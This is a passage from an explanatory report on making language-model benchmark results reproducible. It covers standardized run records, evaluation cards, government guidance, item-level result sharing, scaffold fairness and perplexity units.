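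Every Eval Ever extends the idea to the whole run by storing each run in a file with named fields. Its converters fill in many of these fields from the logs of lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. The table shows how the main fields could look for LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores from Hugging Face's blog post.

| Field | Record for 63.7% | Record for 48.8% |
|---|---|---|
| `source_metadata` | Published document; tested by a third party, Hugging Face | The same |
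| `eval_library` | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 version |
| `model_info` | LLaMA-65B, from Meta | The same |
| `evaluation_name` | MMLU | The same |
| `metric_config` | Accuracy, from 0 to 1; higher is better | The same |
| `score_details` | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| `generation_config` (optional) | Five solved examples; unknown settings left out | The same |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` (optional) | No file of individual answers | The same |

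The two records differ only in their scores and harnesses, so a reader knows to look at the harness for the cause. The reader would still have to find out that one harness had the model generate a letter and the other compared whole answers. The database keeps both records without marking either score as correct. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, so they correct a mistake by adding a new record and linking it to the old one.

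Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the database could include older results with missing details. By May 2026, it had more than 200,000 results covering 2,273 benchmarks. But 71% of them came from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, so the database's size mainly reflects how many published scores its contributors have gathered and isn't evidence that developers have adopted the format.

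Information missing from the original reports is also missing from the database. More than 98% of the results don't include the name of the company or service that ran the model. The largest sources are among the least complete, so the average share of results with this information rises to 27% if each of the database's 31 source formats counts equally. With the same weighting, an average of 23% of results include the temperature.

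### From a pile of records to a readable card

Inconsistent model names are another obstacle. The database's list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 610 and 604 results. Evaluation Cards, the project behind the audit in the previous section, takes its records from Every Eval Ever and merges such variants. It also gives every score a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues use GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" as an example.

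| Level | What it is | Path for GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Scores with different paths can't be mistaken for each other, even if their developers both called the benchmark "MATH". Each card also shows which settings are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether results from different set-ups or organizations differ by more than 5%. Researchers can see which fields are missing, and other readers get a plain-language summary.

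The check for missing settings is so basic that both LLaMA-65B scores could pass it with only the temperature and maximum output length filled in, even though they differ by 15 points. The comparison of set-ups should flag that gap.

Evaluation Cards has no grades or pass mark, because Reuel and colleagues want to show readers what is missing rather than enforce a standard. The drawback is that developers face no penalty for leaving information out. The project takes its information from existing sources, since people have rarely adopted forms and checklists that must be filled in by hand. But the field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained depends entirely on voluntary disclosure, and it was empty throughout the collection. The field for a link to a preregistered evaluation plan was also empty throughout. When Reuel and colleagues published their paper in 2026, they were working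 on integration with Hugging Face and talking to government AI institutes, but they named no leading developer that had agreed to fill in the cards.

### Government guidance

Government bodies have started to publish guidance on benchmark testing, but developers don't have to follow it. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement, describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The public could comment until March 31. In early December, NIST's news page listed no final version, though it listed a newer draft on another kind of evaluation.

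The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES (2026) does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. Many of its practices also apply to agent tests, but it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources for those.

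Tests of agents probably need such guidance most. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the failures. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, while eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model or fully identified the container image used. Ghaderi scored all twelve papers alone and in one pass, so another reader might score them somewhat differently.

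### Releasing the answers item by item

To recalculate a score, readers need the model's answer to each question, not just a complete description of the evaluation. OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results, has about 10 million responses to 155,000 test items, or roughly 65 per item.

Item-level results make paired comparisons possible and let readers correct a benchmark after models have been tested on it. Suppose four HumanEval problems had faulty tests that rejected correct programs and accepted certain wrong ones, and that model A passed three of the four problems and model B passed none.

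| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 164 problems | 150 passed (91.5%) | 149 passed (90.9%) |
| Without the four faulty problems | 147 of 160 passed (91.9%) | 149 of 160 passed (93.1%) |

With item-level results, readers can remove the faulty problems and see that B is ahead, without rerunning either model. Without those results, they would know only that up to four of each model's passes might be undeserved. The results also show that A wrote wrong programs that the faulty tests accepted, possibly because it had seen the benchmark's solutions in training.

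With results from many models, researchers can estimate the difficulty of each question, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues did this for three datasets, including GPQA Diamond and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game. Wordle Arena's items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, so the researchers expect it to distinguish between models for longer than GPQA Diamond will. Average scores alone can't show how much difficulty varies, because models could average 50% on a benchmark of only medium questions or on one split evenly between very easy and nearly impossible questions.

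Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the model and whether another model grades the answers. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out the extra cost of agents and repeated runs, so the real cost would be much higher.

The main drawback of publishing prompts and answers is that it can put test questions on the web, where developers collect training data. This matters little for MMLU and HumanEval, whose questions have been public for years, but a benchmark with secret questions would lose its main protection. But keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*.

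A partial solution is to publish each item's score with a hash, a code calculated from the text of the question and its reference answer. Every Eval Ever uses hashes to match items between runs, which is how Batzner and colleagues discovered that HELM's Entity-Matching runs had no questions in common. Scores and hashes would allow paired comparisons and difficulty estimates without revealing the questions. They would not let anyone check the grading, so the evaluator could release the full text once the benchmark is retired.

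### How much should be the same for everyone?

An error in shared code affects everyone who uses it, as happened with DROP's scoring on the Open LLM Leaderboard. But one shared error is easier to find and fix than dozens of errors in separate code, and if every record includes the software version, readers can tell which scores came before the correction. The best protection is having more than one implementation. The user noticed the impossible ROUGE-L scores only because other researchers had calculated theirs separately. If everyone had used the faulty version, the published scores would also have been close to 1.

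A uniform set-up can also favour some models. Claude 3 needed an extra instruction to answer HELM's standard MMLU prompt with a single letter, and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better at reproducing scientific results with Anthropic's own scaffold than with a general one. Epoch AI therefore uses a standard scaffold to compare models and tailored scaffolds to measure the best performance each model can reach.

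Suppose two models score 60% and 58% with a standard scaffold, and 66% and 75% with scaffolds built for each of them. The standard scores are more useful to someone who wants to swap models in an existing product. The tailored scores are more useful to a company willing to build its product around one model, or to a regulator who wants to know what a model is capable of, but they are fair only if similar work went into both scaffolds. A developer that spends a month on a scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's is partly measuring its own effort, so the report should state how much work went into each scaffold.

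Nor can one metric suit every task. Partial credit makes sense for a list of countries but not for a program that crashes. A standard can still require that each metric has a precise name and a fixed calculation. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, shows why this matters. The software adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the text. It then divides the total by the length of the text and raises *e* to the result:

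perplexity = e^(total / length)

Lower perplexity is better, but the score is normalized by the length of the text, which papers measure in different units. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a set of Wikipedia articles when length is counted in tokens and 8.79 when it is counted in words, although the model's predictions are the same.

Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Someone who compared a compressed Llama-2-7B's perplexity of 8.79 per word with the original's 5.47 per token would conclude that compression had done serious harm, even if it had done none. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reporting standard needs to require separate names for them. lm-evaluation-harness already reports word perplexity and byte perplexity under separate names, and Every Eval Ever keeps those names when it converts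 the results.
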